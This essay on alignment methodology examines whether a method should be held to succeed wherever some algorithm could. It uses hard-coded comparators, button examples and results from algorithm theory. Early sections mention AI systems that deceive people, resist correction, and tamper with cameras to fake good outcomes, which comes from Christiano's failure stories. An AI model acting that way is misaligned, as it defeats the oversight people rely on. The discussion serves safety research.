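# The trivial-algorithm problem: when an alignment method is asked to succeed wherever some algorithm could

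## The relative standard and the algorithm that defeats it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend. Some researchers judge a proposed alignment method by its worst case. They look for a possible situation in which the method would produce a dangerous system, and if they find one, they reject the method, however unlikely the situation is. Almost any method would fail in some situation, and its designer may fairly object that no other method would have done better there. This objection leads to a milder test, which requires a method to succeed only where some algorithm would.

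The trivial-algorithm problem is that the relative standard, which asks a method to succeed only where some algorithm could, is hardly milder than asking it to succeed everywhere. For any particular situation in which a good outcome is possible, some program produces that outcome simply because the right behavior is already written into it, without working anything out. The relative standard therefore exempts only hopeless situations, and the designer has gained almost nothing. Nobody seems to have published the problem in quite this form. The formal version below is a reconstruction from pieces published in arguments among alignment researchers and in the theory of algorithms.

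### Proposals and failure stories

*My research methodology*, a 2021 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes the worst-case approach. Christiano is concerned about what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a given training technique produces such a system depends on facts that are hard to know in advance, such as what neural networks learn and how their behavior changes with scale. Christiano wants a method that works however those facts turn out, so he alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. Once he has such a story, he looks for a better algorithm.

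Christiano's first example is training on human feedback. Developers train a model to predict what cameras will show after a series of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI system searches for actions whose videos people would rate highly. In his failure story, the model learns a more accurate picture of the world than the raters have. Some plans then involve gaining influence through steps the raters cannot follow and using it to tamper with the cameras. A faked video can look better than any real future, so the search selects a plan that fakes the video. Christiano does not know if or when this would happen, but he rules the proposal out because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the real world.

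Stories can also turn out to be incoherent. Against a later proposal, which searches for models of the world that a human can understand, Christiano first imagined an AI system that simulates everything atom by atom. This story was incoherent because no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. He replaced it with a story about a model that is merely alien to human ways of thinking, and concluded that this one could probably happen. He also rejects proposals that cannot compete with an unaligned benchmark. When every proposal looks doomed, he may add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it.

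A commenter under the post put the aim into a formula: there exists an alignment proposal such that, for all plausible worlds, the proposal is safe in that world. The commenter likened Christiano's routine to a family of techniques from programming-language research that collect counterexamples:

1. Start with any proposal and an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a world in which the proposal is unsafe. If there is none, stop.
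3. Add that world to the list, find a proposal that is safe in every world on the list, and return to step 2.

The advantage is that nobody has to consider all proposals and all worlds at once. Each search is for either a single bad world or a single proposal that works in every bad world on a short list.

A *world* here is a complete specification of the facts that decide whether an algorithm's behavior turns out well. Write S(a, w) for "algorithm a succeeds in world w", where a is the method under test. The commenter's formula then holds the method to an *absolute standard*:

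For all w: S(a, w).

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) adopted this standard explicitly. It considers a model that predicts camera footage, and the task is to train an extra component, the "reporter", to answer questions truthfully about things the cameras miss. A "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a case in which it goes wrong. In one such case, the predictive model reasons by inference on a Bayes net, a graph of variables that depend on one another by stated probabilities. The report acknowledges that real neural networks are surely messier, but holds that the strategy is still "not allowed to fail" in this case, however improbable, because the case is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible.

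### A failure story that fits every proposal

Christiano anticipated the objection that any algorithm will be egregiously misaligned under some conditions. He answered that he gave the task a 50% chance of being possible, based largely on optimistic intuitions. Rohin Shah, who was summarizing *My research methodology* for the Alignment Newsletter, raised a more specific version of the objection in the post's comments. He felt that a critic could always offer the failure story that designers cannot fully control what patterns of thought their algorithm learns, or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances.

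Christiano replied that a story has to end with something bad happening. A critic may start with the trivial story, in which the algorithm did not work and then something bad happened, but must then check whether there is a plausible way to fill in all the details.

In Shah's more detailed version, developers train a model M to do task X using algorithm A. While designing A, they fail to consider circumstance C. The model learns a heuristic H that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C, and then C occurs. Shah claimed that this sequence met Christiano's bar, but he did not call it probable. He conceded that if the designers had strong AI assistance, he usually could not name the specific M, X, A, C and H, because they could think of anything he could. But nothing in the sequence depends on what A is. Every bounded designer overlooks something, so the same objection can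 be made to every proposal.

Christiano said that this was basically where he starts. He would next ask what about H and C leads the system to kill people, and keep making the story more concrete. He agreed that this takes discretion. Critics could reject any algorithm if they only had to say "the algorithm fails and then everyone dies", but they would never finish if they had to specify the whole model, with perhaps a billion parameters. Christiano presses for more detail a limited number of times and then admits that the story seems plausible enough.

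Christiano and colleagues exercise the same discretion in a footnote, where they set aside a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana". That reporter fits Shah's template exactly, with the year as circumstance C. They exclude it because they expect realistic regularization, such as pressure during training toward simpler models, to deal with it. They are probably right, but their decision depends on a judgment about training and doesn't follow from the meanings of "possible" and "impossible".

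This is a reasonable way for a single researcher to work, but it is weaker as a standard that two people could apply to the same proposal and expect to agree on. Shah ended by saying that he and Christiano did not really disagree, but that he doubted he could apply the methodology himself.

### Comparing the method with other algorithms

Another way to keep Shah's story from refuting every proposal is to compare each one with the alternatives. The critic has found a real defect if some other algorithm would have succeeded in circumstance C. If C is so unfavorable that no algorithm would have succeeded, the failure doesn't help a designer choose a method.

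Versions of this idea appear in passing in the alignment literature. In the comments on the post *worst case thinking in ai alignment*, one commenter argued that machine learning usually cannot solve problems under worst-case assumptions because of the no free lunch theorem, which says roughly that no learner beats any other on average over all possible problems. Another replied that good predictions are impossible in the worst case, but low *regret* is still a sensible aim. Regret is the amount by which a learner does worse than the best member of some class of rivals. If the data is pure noise, the learner predicts badly, but no rival in a modest class does better, so regret stays low.

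Christiano and colleagues take a different approach to a similar idea. To win a round, their breaker must show that the model gave an unambiguously wrong answer despite knowing better. If the model doesn't know where the diamond is, the reporter attached to it does not lose the round by failing to locate the diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a more recent goal that includes an explicit comparison, which is to have estimators of a neural network's behavior that perform at least as well as sampling.

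The closest formal model is instance optimality, from the theory of algorithms. *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware* defines it relative to a class of algorithms and a class of inputs. An algorithm is instance optimal if, on every input in the class, it uses at most a constant multiple of the resources that each algorithm in the class uses, plus a fixed amount. This is far more demanding than having the best worst case, because the best algorithm to compare against may be different for each input.

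Put success in place of cost and the result is a standard for alignment methods. Let B be the *comparison class*, the set of algorithms that may serve as *comparators*. The *relative standard* is:

For all w: if some b in B has S(b, w), then S(a, w).

The method must succeed in every world where at least one comparator does. If it fails in a world where no comparator succeeds, there is no penalty, and the failure is called an *excused failure*. Let Win(a) be the set of worlds in which a succeeds. The method a passes if Win(a) contains Win(b) for every comparator b in B. Adding a comparator to B can therefore make the standard harder to meet but never easier. The method has to match the combined successes of all the comparators, even if no single comparator succeeds in more than a few worlds.

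### The hard-coded algorithm

The formula does not specify B. The relative standard was meant to excuse a method only where nothing would have worked, so the natural first choice is to let B contain all algorithms. With that choice, the standard fails, by the following argument.

1. Pick any world w in which some available behavior turns out well. Call that behavior x.
2. The behavior x is a finite series of outputs, so a program can store it. Let h be the program that ignores its inputs and produces x.
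3. Running h in w makes x happen, and x turns out well in w. So S(h, w) is true.
4. B contains all algorithms, so it contains h. Hence some b in B has S(b, w).
5. By the relative standard, the method must succeed in w.

The argument relies only on the fact that some available behavior turns out well in w, so it holds for every such world. Failure is therefore excused only in worlds where every available behavior ends badly. In all other worlds the method must succeed, which is what the absolute standard required. This result is called *collapse*. The program h is a *hard-coded algorithm*. It contains the right behavior for one world and would very likely be useless or dangerous in another.

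Nobody in w could have known to run h, which ought to matter, but the formula does not account for it. The order of the quantifiers is "for all w, some b", so the critic chooses the comparator after fixing the world, knowing every fact about it. For the critic's purposes, h only has to exist, even if nobody could find it. The designer, however, must settle on one algorithm a before anyone knows which world is the actual one.

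Step 3 assumes that success depends only on what an algorithm does. If w contains someone who reads the program's source code and reacts badly to stored answers, then x might turn out well when a program works it out and badly when h produces it. The argument as stated doesn't cover such worlds, but they don't save the standard, because the critic can choose a world without the code reader. Adding Christiano's further requirement that the algorithm be competitive doesn't help either, because a program that reads its output from a list needs almost no computation.

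Theorists of algorithms met the same obstacle when they tried to apply instance optimality widely. Afshani, Barbay and Chan, in *Instance Optimal Geometric Algorithms* (2015), give the example of finding the convex hull, the smallest convex polygon around a set of n points in the plane. In a standard model of computation, this takes time proportional to n log n in the worst case. Yet for every input sequence, one can easily design an algorithm whose code depends on that sequence and which solves it in time proportional to n. No single algorithm can match all of these, so no instance-optimal algorithm exists. *An Instance-optimal Algorithm for Bichromatic Rectangular Visibility* (2021) describes a competing algorithm of this kind, which returns a stored answer if the input is the one it was built for and otherwise computes the answer, however long that takes. *On Instance-Optimal Algorithms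 for a Generalization of Nuts and Bolts* (2022) concludes that the competing algorithms must be restricted in some way, because a comparison with code "tailor-made" for the input is too strong.

The parallel is close, but the problem is worse in alignment because the program h does not have to work outside w. In the geometric case, the tailor-made rival still gives correct answers on every other input, and its only unfair advantage is speed.

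The obvious remedy is to restrict B, but it is easy to restrict it too much. If B contains only the method itself, the relative standard becomes "for all w, if S(a, w), then S(a, w)", which every method satisfies, including one that fails in every world. An empty B has the same effect, since no world then has a successful comparator. The standard then has the opposite fault, *vacuity*, in which the comparison class is so small that every or nearly every method passes.

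### Two buttons

A small example shows both faults. An AI system must press one of two buttons, one safe and the other disastrous. In two of the four worlds under consideration, the system has no hint which is which. In the other two, a light reliably marks the safe button.

| World | Safe button | Light | "Always left" | "Follow the light, otherwise left" | "Always right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
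| Left-dark | left | none | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Right-dark | right | none | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Left-lit | left | on the left | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Right-lit | right | on the right | fails | succeeds | succeeds |

Of the two methods that favor the left button, "follow the light, otherwise left" is plainly better because it uses all the available information. It fails in right-dark, where it can only guess. "Always left" fails there too, and also in right-lit, where a light shines on the correct button. A useful standard would excuse the failure in right-dark but count the one in right-lit.

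If B contains all algorithms, both methods fail the relative standard. "Always right" succeeds in right-dark, so both methods must succeed there too, but neither does. This hard-coded algorithm is exactly as simple as "always left".

No cleverer method would have passed, because the system's observations are identical in left-dark and right-dark. A fixed rule presses the same button in both and leads to disaster in one of them. Tossing a coin can't guarantee success in either. The commenter's counterexample loop therefore gets stuck on this example after two rounds. The designer proposes "always left", the critic answers with right-dark, and when the designer switches to "always right", the critic answers with left-dark. No proposal is safe in both worlds.

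Smaller comparison classes do better, up to a point. There are eight fixed rules, since a rule picks one of two buttons in each of three cases: no light, a light on the left, or a light on the right. If B is empty, all eight pass. If B contains only "always left", two pass: "always left" itself and "follow the light, otherwise left". If B also contains "follow the light, otherwise left", only that rule passes, and "always left" fails because of right-lit, which is the verdict one would hope for. If "always right" is added as well, no rule passes.

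Even the hoped-for verdict is partly arbitrary. "Follow the light, otherwise right" uses the light just as well as "follow the light, otherwise left", and its guess in the dark is just as reasonable, yet it fails the standard that the other passes, because a comparator succeeded in left-dark. No choice of fixed rules as comparators would pass both while still failing "always left". Each fixed rule presses some button in the dark, so each succeeds in exactly one of the two dark worlds, and including it in B requires every method to make the same guess. To allow both guesses and still fail "always left", a restriction has to stop a lucky guess from counting as a success that others must match, which shortening the list of comparators does not do.

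### Tests for a restriction

To avoid collapse, any proposed restriction on B must excuse at least some failures in worlds where a good outcome was possible. In the button example, it should excuse the failure of "follow the light, otherwise left" in right-dark, which it cannot do if it still admits "always right" as a comparator in that world.

The standard must also avoid being vacuous, and a natural check is whether it counts "always left" as a failure in right-lit. A standard can be vacuous even if it doesn't compare a method with itself. A commenter under *worst case thinking in ai alignment* pointed out that worst-case optimality can be trivial to achieve, with brute-force search satisfying it. In the button example, suppose a method had only to do as well in its worst world as any algorithm does in its own worst world. Each of the eight rules leads to disaster in some world, so all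 eight tie for best, including those that ignore the light.

The remaining test is *attainability*, which requires that at least one algorithm meet the standard. A standard can fail this test without collapsing. Let B contain "always left" and the perverse rule "left if there is a light, right if there is none". Between them, these comparators succeed in left-dark, right-dark and left-lit. Neither succeeds in right-lit, so failure there is excused and the standard has not collapsed. But a method must now succeed in both left-dark and right-dark, which no algorithm can do.

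The standard can be unattainable even when every rival must be correct on every valid input. *Instance-Optimality of Bidirectional PageRank Estimation* (2025) imposes this requirement and still finds that an instance-optimal algorithm for any NP-hard decision problem would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. One such problem is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. For each formula that can, there is a rival with a working assignment stored in its code. The rival quickly checks that assignment against its input and, if the check fails, falls back on exhaustive search, so it is always correct. An instance-optimal algorithm would have to be nearly as fast on every such formula as the rival that stores its assignment, without having any assignment stored itself.

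## Requiring one comparator to succeed across a set of worlds

"Always right" succeeds in right-dark only by luck, since it fails in left-dark, which looks the same. One way to rule out luck is to make a comparator succeed in more than one world. For each world w, choose a set of worlds C(w) that contains w. A failure in w then counts against the method only if a single algorithm succeeds in every world of C(w):

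For all w: if some b has S(b, v) for every v in C(w), then S(a, w).

The method a still has to succeed only in w, but the order of the quantifiers changes. The critic must now name a single comparator b that succeeds in every world in C(w), rather than a different comparator for each world. An algorithm that only outputs a stored answer for w fails in any world that needs a different answer. Any algorithm can still be considered, but it may qualify as a comparator in one world and not in another, which was impossible with a fixed list B. A weaker condition would require b to succeed in w and only do tolerably in the rest of C(w).

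### How large the set should be

Enlarging C(w) can only excuse more failures. Any algorithm that succeeds in every world of the larger set also succeeds in every world of the original set, so enlarging the set can remove comparators but not add any.

If C(w) contains only w, the hard-coded algorithm for w qualifies and the trivial-algorithm problem returns. If C(w) contains every world and some algorithm succeeds in all of them, the method must too, which is the absolute standard. If no algorithm succeeds in all of them, no failure counts against a method, so every method passes. None of the eight button rules succeeds in both left-dark and right-dark, so all eight would pass, including the rule that presses the button the light does not mark.

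An option between these extremes is to let C(w) contain the worlds in which the system receives the same inputs as in w until it makes its choice. The case for this is that an algorithm's choice can depend only on its inputs and perhaps on random numbers. If some algorithm succeeds in all of these worlds, the inputs were enough to determine a behavior that works, and a method that fails has failed to use them well. If no algorithm does, then any fixed behavior that succeeds in w fails in some other world with the same inputs, and a designer could have chosen it only by luck.

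In the button example, left-dark and right-dark form one set, and each lit world forms a set of its own.

| Worlds in C(w) | Where failures count | Fixed rules that pass |
|---|---|---|
| only w | in all four worlds | 0 of 8 |
| worlds that look the same as w | in left-lit and right-lit | 2 of 8 |
| all four worlds | nowhere | 8 of 8 |

With look-alike sets, only "follow the light, otherwise left" and "follow the light, otherwise right" pass. No list of fixed rules could produce this result. "Always right" still qualifies as a comparator in right-lit, because no other world looks like it. This isn't a problem, since every method gets the same information from the light.

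But the standard excuses any failure in the two dark worlds, even a foolish one, because no algorithm succeeds in both. Suppose a third button is disastrous in all four worlds. A rule that follows the light and presses the third button in the dark still passes.

Logicians who study games with hidden information use nearly the same idea. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) describes a *uniform strategy* as one that assigns the same action in situations the player cannot tell apart. "Always right" is uniform because it presses the same button everywhere, so uniformity alone does not exclude it. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) distinguishes two requirements. Weak uniformity requires a uniform strategy to work only from the actual starting state. Strong uniformity requires it to work from every starting state that the agent cannot distinguish from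 the actual one, which rules out "always right" as a comparator in right-dark. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* also distinguishes knowing that some winning strategy exists from having a strategy that one knows will win. A player in the dark knows that one of the two buttons is safe, but has no strategy that they know will win.

### When the evidence could mislead

The verdict on the buttons depends on which worlds we consider. The original four include no world where the light is wrong. Suppose a critic adds one where the light is on the right and the left button is safe. It looks the same as right-lit, so C(right-lit) now contains both worlds. No algorithm succeeds in both, so "always left" meets the standard in right-lit even though it ignores the light. If the critic also adds the mirror-image world, every failure is excused and the standard is vacuous.

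This is a problem for worst-case reasoning, in which critics may use even very improbable worlds. Under the absolute standard, admitting more worlds makes the method's task harder. With look-alike sets, admitting more worlds can also make failures easier to excuse, because almost any evidence is misleading in some possible world, so someone has to decide in advance which worlds to take seriously.

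The same disagreement arose in an online discussion of automated ontology identification. The hypothetical algorithm takes situations that people have labeled, for instance by whether a diamond is still in a vault, and extends the concept to situations that people cannot label. It must never wrongly answer "yes", and it must handle at least one case beyond the labeled ones. The people who posed the problem suspected that no such algorithm exists. They argued that if its new answers became labels for another round of training, it could extend the concept again and again without ever receiving more information about what people value.

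A commenter recommended a shorter argument that uses two settings, A and B, with the same labeled data and context but different correct answers for some further case x. An algorithm that must be safe has to answer "no" to x in both settings, so it cannot answer every question correctly.

A and B look the same to the algorithm, so C(A) and C(B) both contain A and B. The standard's requirements then depend on how success is defined. If success means answering x correctly, no algorithm succeeds in both settings, so a method may err. If success means never answering "yes" wrongly, an algorithm that always answers "no" succeeds in both, so every method must avoid the false "yes". This seems right for a safety standard, because a method that lacks information may fail to recognize that the diamond is there but shouldn't guess that it is safe.

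Another participant objected that the commenter's argument would also prove statistical learning impossible. Someone who trains a classifier on labeled pictures of cats and dogs might always have had in mind some other question that fits the same labels, though in practice this doesn't happen. That reply is fair for cats and dogs, because nobody takes the rival questions seriously, but the discussion also produced an example where the rival is harder to dismiss. If surgery turned a dog's entire body into its mirror image, the dog would look healthy and then starve, because its biochemistry would be incompatible with all the food on Earth. The same operation would not harm a diamond. A person who had never heard of molecular handedness could not have put this difference into the labels. Whether the standard excuses a method for approving the surgery depends on the method's other inputs, since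 a system given a biochemistry textbook could have worked out that the dog would starve.

### One program for infinitely many inputs

With look-alike sets, the critic can use a different comparator for each kind of input. If there are finitely many kinds, this freedom makes no difference, because one program can store a successful comparator for each kind, check which kind it has received, and run the right comparator. For example, putting left-lit and right-lit into a single set would not change any verdict, because "follow the light, otherwise left" succeeds in both. With infinitely many kinds, the combined program may not exist.

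The standard illustration comes from the theory of computation. We can number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, the system receives a string of n ones and must output "yes" if program n eventually halts when run without input, and "no" otherwise. The strings for which the correct answer is "yes" form a *unary language*, a set of strings built from a single symbol. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no single program answers correctly for every n. But for any particular n, one of two trivial programs answers correctly, either the one that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no".

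Computer scientists call the demand for one program that handles inputs of every length *uniform* computation. In *non-uniform* computation, the program also receives an advice string, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. A unary language has only one string of each length, so a single bit of advice per length decides it, even when the language is undecidable. (This sense of "uniform" is different from the logicians'.)

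All the worlds in this example look different, so each C(w) contains a single world, and a stored "yes" or "no" qualifies as a comparator in every one of them. The method must therefore be right about every program, which is impossible, so the standard fails the attainability test. Grouping the worlds into finite batches of any size doesn't help, because a program can store finitely many answers. Grouping them all together leaves no comparator, and the standard then allows a wrong answer even about a program that halts at its first step. Whether program n halts is a mathematical fact that is the same in every world, so varying the world can't show that a stored answer is right only by luck.

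Grouping inputs by length works better when there are many inputs of each length. For instance, a short stored list of test values is enough to test quickly and without error whether any 32-bit number is prime. A comparator with that list has some advice built in, but it still has to work out the answer for billions of numbers.

### Matching a policy that does well in every environment

A designer may not know which algorithm succeeds across a set of worlds, or how to find it. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that in one important setting a designer can match such an algorithm in the long run without knowing which one it is.

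An agent acts for m rounds in an unknown environment and receives a reward between zero and some fixed maximum in each round. The environment belongs to a known class M, which is finite or countable. Let V(p, e) be the expected total reward of policy p in environment e, and let V*(e) be the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve there. The policy that achieves V*(e) may be tailored to e, much as a hard-coded algorithm is tailored to its world. Hutter calls a policy *self-optimizing* if its average reward per round approaches the best possible average in every environment of M as m grows.

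The Bayes-mixture policy gives each environment e a positive weight k(e), which represents an initial degree of belief. The weights add up to one. The policy maximizes the weighted average of expected reward over all the environments. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimizing for M, the Bayes-mixture policy is too.

To prove this, let p be the policy that is self-optimizing by assumption, and let q be the Bayes-mixture policy (both may depend on m). The shortfall of p in environment e is D(e) = V*(e) − V(p, e), and the shortfall of q is E(e) = V*(e) − V(q, e).

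1. No policy can beat the best possible total, so every shortfall is zero or more.
2. By definition, q has the highest weighted average reward of all policies, so it also has the lowest weighted average shortfall. The sum of k(e)E(e) over all environments is therefore at most the sum of k(e)D(e). Call the latter sum T.
3. Since no term in the sum for q is negative, no single term can exceed T. Hence k(e)E(e) ≤ T for each environment e.
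4. Dividing by the weight gives E(e) ≤ T/k(e).
5. Now divide by m. The shortfall of p per round goes to zero in every environment and never exceeds the maximum reward, so the weighted average T/m goes to zero as well. The weight k(e) does not change with m, so E(e)/m also goes to zero.

Suppose p falls short by at most 3 units in total in every environment, and the true environment has weight 1/100. Then the Bayes-mixture policy falls short by at most 300 units, or 0.0003 per round over a million rounds. The factor 1/k(e), which is 100 here, can be far larger. Under one weighting that Hutter considers, each extra bit in the shortest description of an environment roughly halves its weight, so an environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a factor of around 2^100. Hutter also leaves aside how to compute the policy.

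The theorem's premise swaps the quantifiers, requiring one policy that does well in every environment of the class. This premise holds for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and some policy visits every state infinitely often. Hutter outlines a policy that acts at random for about m^(2/3) rounds, estimates from the results how the environment works, and then acts optimally on the estimate. The random phase takes up a fraction m^(−1/3) of the time, and errors in the estimate reduce the reward per round by about as much. Over a million rounds, the policy explores for about ten thousand rounds and loses on the order of one percent of the reward, up to a constant that depends on the environment.

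An irreversible choice can make the premise fail. Suppose an agent must walk through one of two doors in the first round and can never return. In environment L, the left door leads to one unit of reward per round forever and the right door leads to none. In environment R, the rewards are swapped, and the agent cannot tell the environments apart before choosing. The best possible average reward is 1 in each. An agent that goes left with probability r can expect an average of r in L and 1 − r in R, so its shortfalls from the best average in the two environments add up to 1 however long it runs. No policy is therefore self-optimizing for this class, and the theorem does not apply. After one round the agent knows which environment it is in, but it can no longer act on that knowledge. If it could go back, it would lose only a few rounds of reward after a wrong first guess, and its average would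 recover.

The doors example is a version of the dark buttons example that plays out over time. Many of the failures that concern Christiano are of this kind, since an AI system that has gained control of the cameras may not allow a second attempt. Even where the theorem applies, a self-optimizing policy may do badly for any finite number of rounds. The result is therefore least reassuring about mistakes that people can't recover from, which are the ones that most concern a worst-case critic.

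Hutter also proves that for every class of environments, including those with traps, the Bayes-mixture policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average than q, but q was chosen to maximize that average. Applied to the button rules, Pareto-optimality would rule out the one that presses the third button in the dark, because "follow the light, otherwise left" does at least as well in every world and better in left-dark. With the original four worlds and eight rules, the same two rules pass as with the look-alike sets. But Pareto-optimality depends on the choice of worlds in the same way the look-alike sets do. With both misleading-light worlds included, each of the eight rules succeeds in exactly three of the six worlds and no two succeed in the same three, so all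 eight are Pareto-optimal.

### A lower bound on communication

Lower bounds often depend on the same order of quantifiers. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as N agents, some human and some artificial, exchanging messages until their estimates of M quantities agree to within ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. The main lower bound is that there exist quantities, sets of inputs and starting beliefs for which every protocol requires the agents to exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits.

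*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version, contains the proof. The proof centers on a problem in which two agents each hold a random whole number from a range of 2^n values and must estimate the sum of the two numbers divided by 2^(n+1). If one agent sends t bits about its number, it can send at most 2^t different messages. After any one message, the other agent's best estimate is within ε of the correct value for only a small share of the range, proportional to ε. Together, the possible messages cover a share at most proportional to 2^t times ε. This share must reach about 1 − δ, so t has to grow like log(1/ε), and each halving of the tolerance ε requires about one more bit.

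Nayebi then multiplies this bound by the number of tasks and the number of pairs of agents. Multiplying by pairs looks doubtful for this quantity, because one message can serve many pairs. The agents could pass a running total down a line and send the final sum back, using a number of messages proportional to N, each only slightly longer than before. The bound for two agents does not depend on multiplying by pairs.

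That bound holds even when the quantity and the starting beliefs are fixed, provided the agents' numbers remain random. If the numbers are fixed too, the bound disappears, because some protocol has the correct sum for those numbers written into it and prints it without exchanging any bits. Nayebi does not discuss this protocol, which is another example of the hard-coded algorithm. A method whose message budget is too small is therefore still required to succeed if C(w) contains only the actual numbers, but not if C(w) contains all the numbers the agents might have held.

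The result also concerns the worst case over quantities. Agreeing on some quantities takes a lot of communication, while agreeing on others, such as a constant, takes none. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. That would follow if human values were numerous and took as much communication as the quantities in the proof, but the proposition does not establish this.

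Another of Nayebi's results uses a different order, in which the critic chooses the task after seeing the protocol. For any protocol of a certain type, in which agents estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, there is a task on which the agents must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message, where ν measures how far apart their starting beliefs are. So no protocol of this type needs few samples on every task, but the result doesn't rule out another protocol that needs few samples on the task the critic chose.

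### Overlapping sets

A standard that requires one comparator to succeed across a whole set of worlds can still be impossible for any one method to meet. Suppose that action x works only in worlds 1 and 2, action y works only in worlds 2 and 3, and the system receives the same inputs in all three. Let C(1) contain worlds 1 and 2, and let C(3) contain worlds 2 and 3. An algorithm that always does x succeeds throughout C(1), so the method must succeed in world 1, where only x works. An algorithm that always does y succeeds throughout C(3), so the method must also succeed in world 3, where only y works. No algorithm can guarantee success in both worlds 1 and 3, because its inputs are the same in each.

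A critic could arrive at such sets just by requiring comparators to still succeed after small changes to the world. If C(w) contains the worlds that differ from w in at most one fact, world 2 can differ from worlds 1 and 3 by one fact each, while worlds 1 and 3 differ from each other by two.

The remedy is to divide the worlds into non-overlapping sets, keeping worlds with the same inputs together. Grouping by input always gives such a division, because if worlds 1 and 2 have the same inputs, and worlds 2 and 3 do too, then all three have the same inputs. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) ensures such a division by assuming that indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, which sorts states into separate groups. It also assumes that an agent has the same actions available in states it cannot distinguish.

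If there are finitely many sets of worlds, a suitable method always exists. For each set where some algorithm succeeds in every world, the method stores one such algorithm. It then identifies the set from its inputs and runs the stored algorithm. This construction can fail when there are infinitely many sets, as in the halting example.

In the example with x and y, all three worlds now fall into one set. No action works in all of them, so failure is excused in every one. Something similar happens in a group when one agent cannot tell world 1 from world 2 and another cannot tell world 2 from world 3. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) distinguishes the relation that combines the agents' individual uncertainties, which can produce overlapping sets, from its transitive closure, which represents common knowledge. The closure also links worlds 1 and 3, because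 both are linked to world 2. This removes the overlap, but the larger sets excuse more failures.

### Observations that depend on earlier actions

Grouping worlds by input is straightforward only if the inputs arrive before the system acts. If the dark room contains a lamp, the system can switch it on, which reveals the safe button, or smash it. If it smashes the lamp, left-dark and right-dark still look the same when it has to press a button. If comparators also have to start from that moment, no single one can succeed in both worlds, so the method is excused from succeeding even though the system could have switched on the lamp.

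Fixing the sets before the first action closes this loophole. Left-dark and right-dark look the same at the start, and an algorithm that uses the lamp succeeds in both, so a method that smashes the lamp and fails is not excused. But the set could also include two worlds that look the same at the start but in which the lamp's switch sets off a bomb, one for each safe button. An algorithm that touches the switch fails in the bomb worlds, and one that leaves it alone has to guess which button is safe. No algorithm succeeds in all four worlds, so every failure is excused, even that of a method that switches on the lamp, survives, sees that the right button is safe and presses the left one.

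A stricter version applies the test at every moment. A failure counts against a method if, at some earlier point, an algorithm could have taken over and succeeded in every world consistent with what had happened so far. Under this version, it counts as a failure when a method presses the left button after seeing that the right one is safe. If there are no bomb worlds, failing after smashing the lamp counts too. A single algorithm can meet the stricter version if there are finitely many possible histories. It can do anything until some algorithm is guaranteed to succeed from that point, and must then run such an algorithm and stick with it. But the stricter version never requires a method to take a risk to gain information. If bomb worlds are included, failure still doesn't count against a method that leaves the lamp alone and guesses in the dark, or against one that smashes the lamp.

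## Limiting the comparator's compute and program length

Look-alike sets restrict where a comparator has to succeed, but the comparator may still run for a billion years or contain a table the size of a library. A designer could ask for a limit on its running time or on the length of its code. These limits exclude different comparators, though they are easy to confuse.

### A cap on running time

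Suppose a sign beside the two buttons shows a 600-digit number, the product of two large primes, and the left button is safe exactly when the smaller prime ends in 1 or 3. A program that tries every possible divisor in turn will find the smaller prime, so it succeeds in every such world. A method that cannot find the prime therefore fails the relative standard. This seems unfair, because trying all the divisors would take vastly longer than the age of the universe.

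A cap on running time addresses this complaint. Let B contain only the programs that finish within t steps on a given machine, where t is roughly the number of steps the method itself may take. This excludes the program that tries every divisor.

The cap removes the comparator that works out the answer, but it keeps "always left" and "always right", which each guess in a single step. One of them is correct whatever the number is, so the method's failure still counts. Look-alike sets don't help either, because two worlds with the same number on the sign also have the same safe button.

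Any cap on running time has this problem. A hard-coded algorithm runs only for as long as it takes to print its output, and no other program can produce the same output much faster. So if some program produces the right behavior within the cap, a hard-coded one almost certainly does too. The method is therefore excused for failing only when carrying out the right behavior would itself exceed the cap, so the cap does little to fix the standard.

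### Counting short programs

A program can look up stored answers quickly, but storing them makes it longer. Suppose a system must choose between left and right 100 times, with no clues and no feedback until the end, and only one sequence of choices is safe. There are 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible sequences, and each is the safe one in a different possible world.

Now let B contain only programs of at most 80 bits. There are 2^k programs of k bits, so B contains fewer than 2^81 programs. In the dark, each program produces at most one sequence, so together they succeed in fewer than 2^81 of the 2^100 worlds. That is less than one in 2^19, or about two in a million. In each of the other worlds, a hard-coded algorithm would still succeed, but it is longer than 80 bits, so no comparator in B succeeds and failure is excused.

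The few worlds that remain include those whose safe sequence has a simple pattern, such as left every time or right every time. Very short programs produce these sequences, so the method must go left every time in one world and right every time in the other. The two worlds look the same, so no method can do both, and the standard is still unattainable.

A single pair of buttons shows this more plainly, because "always left" and "always right" are about as short as programs get. Suppose "always left" is slightly shorter. As the length limit rises, "always left" passes until the limit admits "always right", and after that no rule passes. Rules that follow the light are longer, so the limit admits them only after that point. No length limit gives the desired verdict, which is to fail "always left" and pass a rule that uses the light. A length limit doesn't resolve the halting example either,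 because "always yes" and "always no" are both short.

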